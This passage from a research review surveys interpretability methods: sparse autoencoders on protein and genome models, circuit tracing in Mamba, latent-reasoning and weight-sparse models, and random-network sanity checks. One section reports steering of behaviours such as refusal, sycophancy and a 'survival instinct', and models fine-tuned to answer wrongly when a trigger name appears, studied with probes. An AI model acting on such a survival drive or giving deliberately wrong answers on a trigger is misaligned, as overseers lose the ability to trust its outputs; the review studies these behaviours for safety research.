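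An SAE's training data also affects which features it finds. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested Evo 2 on 55 comparisons with human genome annotations. SAE features did better than the raw activations in 42 of them, and 26 of those had an F1 above 0.7. Training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA recovered more features of the human genome from the same Evo 2 model. A concept's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

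### Does the network use what the features represent?

As with probes, a match doesn't show that the network uses what it represents. *From conservation scores to language models* (2026) makes this point about an analysis of a protein model's attention. In that analysis, up to 63% of the model's strongest attention links joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance.

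Simon and Zou ran a small causal test on features for collagen-like sequences, in which the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a visible glycine and hid the amino acid three places later. Increasing the features' activations at the visible glycine made the network more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. As a control, they increased the activations of features that detect glycine, which affected only the position they changed. The network therefore uses the collagen features to continue the pattern, although a repeat of three is among the simplest patterns in biology.

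*Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, 2025) studies contact prediction, a harder task in which a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion weights predicts which amino acids touch in the folded protein. The SAEs came from Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), whose paper *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* proposes SAE features as a source of hypotheses about biological mechanisms.

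They looked for cases in which a tiny change to the input made a large difference. With most of an enzyme called MetXA hidden, the model scored 0.02 at recovering the contacts between two distant segments. Revealing two more amino acids raised the score to 0.58. They then patched activations from the failed run into the successful one, one feature at one position at a time. To keep 70% of the successful score, they needed to preserve only 2,401 of roughly 13 million combinations of feature and position. For a second protein, they needed 1,801. The percentages are 0.022% and 0.015%, but an SAE leaves most features at zero at any position, so the share of active features is larger.

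The team identified two steps in the computation. First, features in an early layer detect short patterns. These features then affect later ones that recognise whole domains. For example, one early feature is active two positions before the amino acid isoleucine, and in MetXA it switched on only when the team revealed the isoleucine. Disabling connections between the two groups of features confirmed that the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

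Nainani and colleagues then checked their labels on other proteins. The short-pattern features all matched their labels. Of the 23 features they had proposed as domain detectors, 18 separated proteins with the domain from those without it at an AUROC of at least 0.95. This means that a random protein with the domain would activate the feature more strongly than a random protein without it at least 95% of the time.

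Even so, much of the computation remains unexplained. In layer 12, the circuit for MetXA needed 50 combinations of feature and position. The team identified only eight as detecting domains and couldn't readily assign a role to most of the others. The network needs those other features, but nobody knows what they represent. In layer 8, features named after unrelated protein families mattered more than the feature for MetXA's own family. The team suggests that the model compares the protein with similar folds. Alternatively, the names may be too narrow, since they came from the proteins that activate each feature most strongly.

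A researcher who studied only the SAE's features in layer 8 would also have missed most of what the network needed for the second protein. The part of that layer's activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct was enough on its own to reach a score of 0.59, compared with 0.86 in the successful run.

### Checking against the laboratory

Causal interventions show whether the network uses a feature, but not whether the feature corresponds to anything in nature. A network could rely on a pattern that is an accident of its training data. In biology, researchers can find out by changing the protein itself and measuring what happens, even when no existing concept describes the feature. In chess, they can check a feature's proposed meaning against the rules, but they can test a strategic idea that nobody has had yet only by seeing whether it wins games.

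Few interpretability studies have tested in the laboratory whether a model's features reveal new biology. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that changing selected features made a protein model generate enzymes with higher predicted activity, but this was not a laboratory measurement. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer. It applies SAEs to a protein model fine-tuned on melting temperatures of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Because the model was trained to fit those temperatures, a feature that tracks them isn't an independent discovery. Stronger evidence would be that altering an amino acid picked out by an unnamed feature changes the melting temperature as predicted from the feature.

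Gujral, who has trained SAEs on protein models, told MIT News that people might learn new biology from opening up the models "at some point when the models get a lot more powerful". Until someone confirms such a discovery in a laboratory, the strongest results from protein and genome models are about concepts biologists already had.

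## Whether methods carry over to other architectures

Researchers developed most interpretability methods for language models by studying transformers. If another architecture replaced transformers, some of that work might become useless. This became a practical concern in 2023, when Mamba and other new recurrent networks began to match transformers of the same size at predicting text.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer's attention heads compare each token with all the earlier ones and copy information from the relevant ones. The network keeps a separate record of every token, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A recurrent network instead keeps a fixed-size summary, called the state, and updates it at each token. Mamba belongs to a family of recurrent networks called state-space models.

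*SinkState* (2026) gives a formula that covers Mamba-2, a later version, and with small changes several related designs:

H_t = α_t H_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ  y_t = H_t q_t

H_t is the state after token t, and y_t is the output. The network stores a value v_t under a key k_t, which works like an address, and retrieves values with a query q_t. The number α_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the network keeps.

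Suppose each value is a single number, the state is a pair of numbers, and α is always 0.9. The first token stores 5 under the key (1, 0), the second stores 2 under (0, 1), and the third stores 10 under (0.6, 0.8). The state goes from (5, 0) to (4.5, 2) to (10.05, 9.8). A query of (1, 0), which matches the first token's key, now returns 10.05. The first token contributes 4.05 and the third contributes 6, but this split can't be read from the state alone, whereas a transformer would still store each token's key and value separately.

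Researchers can recover the split by going back to the tokens. When α is constant, the output is also

y_t = Σ α^{t−s} (k_s · q_t) v_s

summed over every token s up to t, so the factor in front of each value acts as an attention weight. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that a reformulation of Mamba allows people to use techniques similar to those for transformers. Other methods need repair. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces an output back through the layers and divides the credit among the inputs. Researchers had to modify it for Mamba because of the network's activation function, its state and its gating, in which the network multiplies two streams of numbers together.

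In both Mamba and the transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, like the blocks in AlphaZero's network. A method that only reads or edits this total should have a good chance of working on either.

### Steering and reading recurrent networks

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three such methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. One was steering, which pushes a model towards a behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the running total. The vector is the average of the activations over examples of the behaviour minus the average over examples of the opposite. The team steered seven behaviours, including refusal and a survival instinct. They compared a 2.8-billion-weight Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, and a 7-billion-weight RWKV model with Llama 2.

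Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and at most 0.2 in BTLM, and barely affected sycophancy in either. The effects were often slightly smaller in the recurrent networks than in the transformers, although the team had expected the compressed state to make recurrent networks easier to steer. Editing the state itself also worked. After the team added a state vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV told a story about dogs in French. Editing the state and the running total together was only slightly more effective than editing just one.

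Another method was the tuned lens, which refines the logit lens by fitting a linear adjustment for each layer before decoding a prediction from that layer. In three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model, the decoded predictions improved from layer to layer, as they do in transformers. Mamba's earliest layers were a harmless exception. The lens returns the input word there instead of a prediction, because Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

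The last test is the closest to a safety application. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". As with transformers, linear probes trained only on easy "Alice" prompts could pick out the correct answer in hard "Bob" prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance.

These results are encouraging, but all three methods work mainly on the running total, which both designs share. The results don't show whether researchers can follow a computation through the parts that differ.

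### Tracing a computation through Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tried to apply interpretability methods to Mamba using a task that researchers had already studied in transformers. The model reads something like "Then Ana, Ben and Carl went to the park. Ana and Carl gave a ball to" and should continue with "Ben". Their Mamba model has 370 million weights and 48 layers, and it gets about 96% of these prompts right.

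The researchers patched in activations from prompts with different names to find the important layers. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. They then blocked every layer from passing task-relevant information between tokens and restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first to be restored. Layer 0 was necessary in only 18% of cases, so it seems to mostly process each token separately.

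Mamba can move information between tokens through the state or through a convolution, a small component that mixes each token with the few before it. Patching the convolution's parts separately showed that layer 39 uses it to shift each name one position forward before the name enters the state. Because of this shift, anyone who applied a transformer method unchanged and probed at the name's own position would be looking in the wrong place.

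The pair also computed an average vector for each name. When they subtracted one name's average from the input to layer 39's state and added another's, the model's preference switched to the new name more than 95% of the time. Simple addition therefore seems enough to describe how this layer stores names. The vectors were interchangeable among the first three names in a prompt, but worked much less well when swapped between a name's first and second mention.

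Automatic tools for finding circuits worked too. One selected a set of connections between layers that kept at least 85% accuracy, and another trimmed that set to a circuit that scored 88% on new prompts. But these tools don't show what each part of the circuit does. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call their explanation partial because they don't know what the earlier layers contribute, how the later layers decode the answer, or why the names shift.

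### Comparing features between the two designs

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer and a Mamba model learn the same features. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of the transformer Pythia-160M and a Mamba model with 130 million weights. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with it.

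A correlation below 1 could have several causes, since even two SAEs trained on the same model differ. The team therefore made two further comparisons:

| What the Pythia features were matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another random start | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than retraining the transformer did. But individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models. Someone who compared only neurons would have concluded that the two networks had little in common.

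The true gap may be slightly larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature was compared with about 590,000 features in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia model, and a larger pool tends to contain a better match. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features shared a theme but differed in which examples activated them most. Both models had learned from the same collection of text, which must account for some of the similarity.

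Wang and colleagues also looked for a circuit, found in many transformers, that predicts "B" when a text includes "A B" and later "A" again. In a transformer, one attention head records at B that A came before it, and another uses that record to find B when A returns. Mamba has no attention heads but uses the same algorithm. The convolution in layer 17 combines A and B and writes them into the state, and the model retrieves B from there when A returns. The information enters the state one token after B, a delay similar to the one Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in a larger Mamba.

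### Later work on Mamba

The 2024 studies are early results on small models. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives a fuller account of a single task, in which the model reads a list of pairs and must recall the second item of a pair when it sees the first. The compressed state has no clear meaning on its own, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary produces a readable table of the pairs. The convolution copies the second item and shifts the first item forward, so the network can store the second under the first. This would explain a shift of one token, but not the extra delay after B in *Towards Universality*.

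Another 2026 paper, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, uses an interpretation of Mamba to intervene on it and reports better performance. It also proposes a redesigned network, Stable-Mamba, that combines several changes. The paper doesn't test them separately, so Stable-Mamba's improvement can't confirm any particular part of the interpretation.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) describes a harder case in Mamba-2, which has a gate that controls how strongly each token affects the state. The gate gives disproportionate weight to boundary tokens such as line breaks. This pattern is easy to detect, but its cause is hard to locate, and more than one circuit can account for it. Many companies now release hybrid models, which combine many recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Tracing a computation through a hybrid may require tools for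 both kinds of layer.

### Models that reason without words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read these steps, though they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Latent-reasoning models don't put their reasoning into words. One of them, Coconut, feeds the activations from its last layer directly back in as the next input at each step. Another, CODI, does the same but also learns to match the internal states of a version that reasons in words, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains.

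*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) notes that Coconut's training rewards steps that lead to the right output, whether or not the steps mean anything by themselves. It proposes two tests. The first changes the steps, which should change the answer if the model uses them to reason. The second asks questions designed to make shortcuts misleading, which the model should get wrong if it relies on those shortcuts.

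*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied CODI on chains of arithmetic whose correct intermediate values are known. In a simplified example, the model starts with 2 and receives the inputs 3 and 1. At each step it squares the current value and adds the next input, so the intermediate value is 7 and the answer is 50. On short chains, CODI's internal steps contained the correct intermediate values. The final input, 1 in this example, took a more direct route and joined the rest of the calculation only near the output.

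On longer and harder chains, CODI kept only some of the later intermediate values or showed no sign of step-by-step calculation. Liang and Pan argue that this depends on the mathematics of the task. In some chains the early inputs soon stop mattering, so the model can skip most of the steps, while in others every input continues to matter and the sequence of internal steps becomes unstable. The model may therefore never have computed the missing steps, rather than the researchers' tools having failed to detect them.

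According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), training both Coconut and CODI with more latent steps can make the steps collapse into nearly identical states. The individual steps then have little separate meaning to interpret.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) notes that the interpretability work in the papers introducing these models was mostly case studies. Arithmetic is also unusually convenient to study because researchers know which intermediate numbers to look for, whereas they have no list of expected intermediate steps for a question about law or medicine.

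### Diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time. A diffusion language model produces a whole passage at once, usually starting from blanks, and improves it over several passes. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first framework for applying SAEs to these models. It reports that the SAEs find interpretable features, and that steering with these features often works better than in ordinary language models.

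An SAE can be trained on almost any network because it needs only activation vectors. Its success on another architecture is evidence that features can be found there, but weaker evidence that circuits can. A diffusion language model processes the same position many times while the words around it change, so an explanation of its output would need to follow features from one pass to the next as well as from layer to layer.

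### Training a transformer to be easier to interpret

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made transformers weight-sparse so that existing ideas about circuits would work better on them, instead of adapting the tools to a new design.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a training method that adds one operation to ordinary training. After each update, it keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in every table and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two nonzero weights, a table containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. The limit tightens during training until only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero in the sparsest models. The researchers also kept only about a quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

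The models learned to predict Python code. The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still reach a loss of 0.15 when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. The team compared the sizes of these circuits with those of circuits in ordinary, or dense, models to measure the 16-fold difference.

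The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The circuit's parts have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

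A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Extra tokens lower the average, which could fool the circuit. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a single bracket among 10. The team therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, even with no part of it removed, so the explanation passed a more direct test than most explanations of networks have.

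These examples are favourable because the team interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, which it chose for their apparent simplicity. Each took about a day. The bracket circuit has far more connections to the rest of the network than the quotation-mark circuit, and the team doubts that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task. In the more complex circuits, individual parts still mix several concepts.

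Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast at multiplying full tables of numbers but gain little speed from zeros scattered through them. The team thinks such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the computing requirements "terrible" and says having to train new models is a downside they accept to get very clean circuits.

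Removing weights from a trained model would take less compute than training a sparse one, but it may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed up to 90% of the weights from trained image transformers. Circuits contained 7.3% of the attention heads and MLP units in the original model, and 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned models. The two studies differ too much for a close comparison, but removing weights evidently isn't enough to make a computation simpler. A network may have to be trained with sparse weights to benefit from them.

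### What sparse models reveal about ordinary ones

If dense models compute things in the same way as sparse ones, researchers could learn from small sparse models what to look for in large dense ones. There is some evidence that they do, because long nested lists caused errors in both sparse models and dense models of similar ability, although two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons.

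Gao and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Small translators called bridges convert activations between the two models at each stage. When the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of choosing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

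This shows that the sparse model can help researchers find a meaningful direction in the dense model's activations, but not that the dense model has the same circuit. The team had also trained the sparse model to imitate the dense one, and the network had only four layers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models, which are to extract sparse circuits from dense models or to make the training more efficient. It offers no guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

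The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on sparse circuits but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations". One possible reason is that the search accepts any set of parts that gives the right answers while the rest of the network is frozen, even if the full network never solves the task that way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The bracket circuit is less vulnerable to this objection because it predicted errors in the full network. For the 17 tasks whose circuits nobody interpreted by hand, the evidence comes mainly from freezing or deleting parts.

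## Known machines and random networks as checks on the methods

The tests used in feasibility studies can miss structure that people could have understood, or detect structure that isn't there. Researchers can't easily notice either error in an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows what structure it contains. They can check for missed structure by trying their methods on a machine that people already understand, and for false structure by trying them on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

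### A microprocessor that people already understood

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip's surface and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) connect, so every transistor could be simulated. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. Like researchers studying a neural network, they had complete data and could change anything in the system.

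Engineers understand this chip at several levels. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead a researcher to an explanation like this.

In one experiment, the researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 mattered to only one or two games. A researcher who saw these real effects but didn't know the chip might conclude that some of the 385 were "Donkey Kong transistors", but they belong to simple parts, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game.

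The other analyses were no more helpful. Some transistors switched at rates that depended on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons respond to light, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present directly helped set it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were only a by-product of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

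Jonas and Kording also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which other researchers later applied to AlphaZero and the CoinRun network. Some of the six patterns they found closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, but knowing that the chip has a clock doesn't explain how it adds two numbers. The same caution applies to a factor in AlphaZero that marks threats on the board.

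Computer science students routinely learn how processors like this chip work, yet these experiments, if treated as a test of whether people can understand it, would have suggested that they can't. The failure of a set of methods is therefore weak evidence that a system can't be interpreted.

Jonas and Kording concede that better experiments might have succeeded. Starting a game involves many functions at once, but if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition, removing transistors might have shown which ones were responsible for it. A researcher who already understood binary arithmetic could also have searched for an adder.

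Much of the research on neural networks already tests specific hypotheses. Jenner's team, for example, looked for a look-ahead mechanism by comparing chess positions that differed only slightly. The microprocessor study is therefore a stronger criticism of exploratory analysis than of this kind of experiment. But this defence requires a good hypothesis, which is much easier to find for chess than for proteins.

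### Tests with a known answer

A chip differs from a neural network in many ways, so results on one may not carry over to the other. *Tracr* (2023) provides a closer comparison. It is a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. If the program calculates what share of the letters so far are "x", researchers know which parts of the network do the calculation and can check whether an interpretability tool finds them. If the true circuit has 10 connections and the tool returns 8, of which 6 are correct, the tool has missed 4 and falsely reported 2.

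*Tracr* also proposes replacing part of a trained network with a compiled part that should do the same job. If the network still works, the researchers probably understood the part they replaced. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard for understanding a region of the brain.

Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones, and *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. They are also tidier, because compiling a network doesn't require mixing unrelated calculations. A tool that works on compiled networks therefore still needs a harder test, though one that fails on them probably won't work on trained networks either.

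Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They gave each of 3,200 features a random direction in a 100-dimensional activation space and made about 20 features active at a time. They then trained SAEs with settings to match, using 3,200 dictionary entries with about 20 active at a time.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the 3,200 features. One of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. The team then made some features much rarer than others, which is more realistic. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%. Almost all the features they found were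 among the most common.

There are many ways to write the same 100 activations as a sum of directions chosen from 3,200, so an SAE can reconstruct activations without finding the true features. Finding them is easier when there are fewer features per activation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recovered almost all of 512 artificial features from 256 activations when they set the sparsity penalty well. Nobody knows the ratio of features to activations in a large language model, so we can't say how many features an SAE misses there.

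### Probes that learn the concept themselves

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar false positives, many harder to correct. In its demonstration, a probe on BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, even though the model's weights were random.

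Suppose a layer only records which word it has received, and a researcher trains a probe on it to predict parts of speech. The word "walk" appears many times in the training data, usually labeled "verb", so the probe learns to predict "verb" from the activations for "walk". If 90% of the words in new text have their usual part of speech, the probe will be right 90% of the time. The probe learned the parts of speech from the labels, because the layer contains no information about them beyond the word itself.

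Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label and uses it throughout the text, so "walk" might always be an adjective and "river" always a verb. Since no network could have learned these labels beforehand, the probe has to memorise them. The researcher then calculates

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

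Every word has only one label in the control task, so the probe in the example would score 100% on it and have a selectivity of 90 − 100 = −10 points. A probe that scored 95% on the real task and 65% on the control would have a selectivity of 30 points, which is much better evidence that the layer represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which supports the use of simple probes.

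*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best probe for the control task therefore only memorises, which may not be what the real task requires.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem with using random labels as a control. Its probe scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the random labels, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, while other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether a high control score must come from the probe alone, since activations that identify each word clearly would also make random labels easier to learn.

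Another approach, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that follow a simple rule take fewer bits than labels a probe has to memorise, so the measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as how accurately the probe predicts them.

The random-network control from earlier sections helps here too, because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, which the probe can use. If the probe scores 90% on the random network and 95% on the trained one, training accounts for only 5 percentage points.

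### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier's answer. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map for "bird" looked convincing if it highlighted the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones and, in a separate test, trained networks on randomly labelled images. If a map depends on what the network has learned, either change should alter it greatly.

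Some methods produced much the same map anyway. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to edge detection, which can outline the objects in a picture without a trained network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. A network trained on randomly labelled digits could do no better than guess, but many methods still gave a sensible-looking explanation of why it recognised a zero.

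The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, which is how much the network's answer would change if the pixel changed slightly. When researchers apply this method to an image of a bird, the bird's outline remains visible however many of the network's layers they randomise. To see why, suppose the background pixels have the value 0 and the bird's pixels have the value 1. The product is then 0 everywhere outside the bird, whatever the network has learned.

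The choice of measurement also matters. For some methods, the maps before and after randomisation looked very similar to a person but differed clearly in a numerical comparison. Researchers should therefore decide in advance what would count as a change.

Later methods have passed the check, including those in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method that produced meaningless noise would also pass if the noise changed with the weights.

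### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues applied the same check to SAEs, using Pythia, a family of transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with several random versions. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the table that turns tokens into vectors and randomised everything else. They also tested the models as they were before training. As a control, they ran the trained models with each token's usual vector replaced by a new random one every time the token appeared.

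They trained SAEs on each version and asked a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe 100 features from each SAE. Llama then used its descriptions to judge whether words marked in new examples activated the feature. The team measured its accuracy by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, so the test became worse at separating trained networks from random ones as the models grew.

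The features of trained and untrained networks differed more than their scores did. One feature in an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Features like this score well because anyone who notices the word can predict when they will be active.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an SAE can find features in a network that has learned nothing. One is that text already has the structure an SAE is designed to find, because most words are rare and each has its own vector, and random weights preserve this structure. In the earlier star example, three features had the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the next layer has arbitrary weights that turn (x, y) into (2x, x + y), the directions become (2, 1), (−1, 0.37) and (−1, −1.37). Each feature still has its own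 direction, so an SAE can still find it.

The other possible reason is that random networks make their activations sparser than their inputs. The team's experiments with toy data gave some support to both explanations but didn't establish which matters more in transformers.

The team also found that it could better separate trained from random networks by measuring how widely a feature's activations spread over different tokens. It measured this spread as entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and were still easy to describe.

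Participants in a LessWrong thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, mostly blamed the scoring method rather than SAEs. One pointed out that the AI company Anthropic had already tried an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. The SAE found many features for single tokens, and others that Anthropic's researchers couldn't make sense of. Heap and colleagues also don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

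Another participant was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. This reply is less reassuring because it could also apply to trained networks. A feature might correspond to something real in the text and still have little to do with how the network processes it.

The problem seems less serious outside language. Heap's team cites earlier research in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess transformers than in random ones, probably because a chess concept such as a knight fork isn't written in the input the way a word is. Simon and Zou found a similar gap between their trained and scrambled protein models. Results from chess and protein models that include this comparison are therefore more convincing than a count of "interpretable" features in a language model without it.

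Other methods can separate trained and random language models too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaning in the models' own activations instead of SAE features:

| Model | Average score, random weights | Average score, trained | Scores of at least 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

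The random models still scored above 0.5, the value for chance, because similarities between the input vectors survive random weights.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov's team kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions stayed random while the encoder learned. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder's weights stayed random, and the SAE learned only its thresholds and directions. In the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change but had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

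The table shows results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as whether a review is positive, from a single feature. The editing score measures how well one fact can be changed without disturbing others, for example changing the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as the city's language.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
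|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the soft-frozen version's features were also nearly as accurate as descriptions of the fully trained SAE's features (0.88 compared with 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines "match" trained SAEs, and that the usual tests can't show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features.

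Across all the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so "match" is too strong. The random version with the best probing score is also one of the worst at editing. The editing score averages success at changing the fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better.

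The soft-frozen version, which comes closest overall, is also not very random. Let w be a feature's random starting direction and f a true feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction 0.8w + 0.6f stays within the limit but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature, so the SAE can still learn a lot. The team also tried a tighter limit that allows a similarity of only about 0.31. The probing score was 0.64 and the editing score 0.68, which is still a smaller drop than we might expect. These tests seem too easy, even if the trained SAEs are better than the paper's summary suggests.

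*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found a clearer advantage for learned features when matching corresponding items in knowledge graphs, program code and libraries of formal mathematics. The researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had 131,072 features and roughly the same average number active. The SAE met the criterion they had set in advance, which was to be significantly ahead in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because 11% of the random features were never active on a test sample. Still, the result suggests that a more demanding task can reveal a difference that the standard tests mostly miss.

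### Which controls a feasibility study needs

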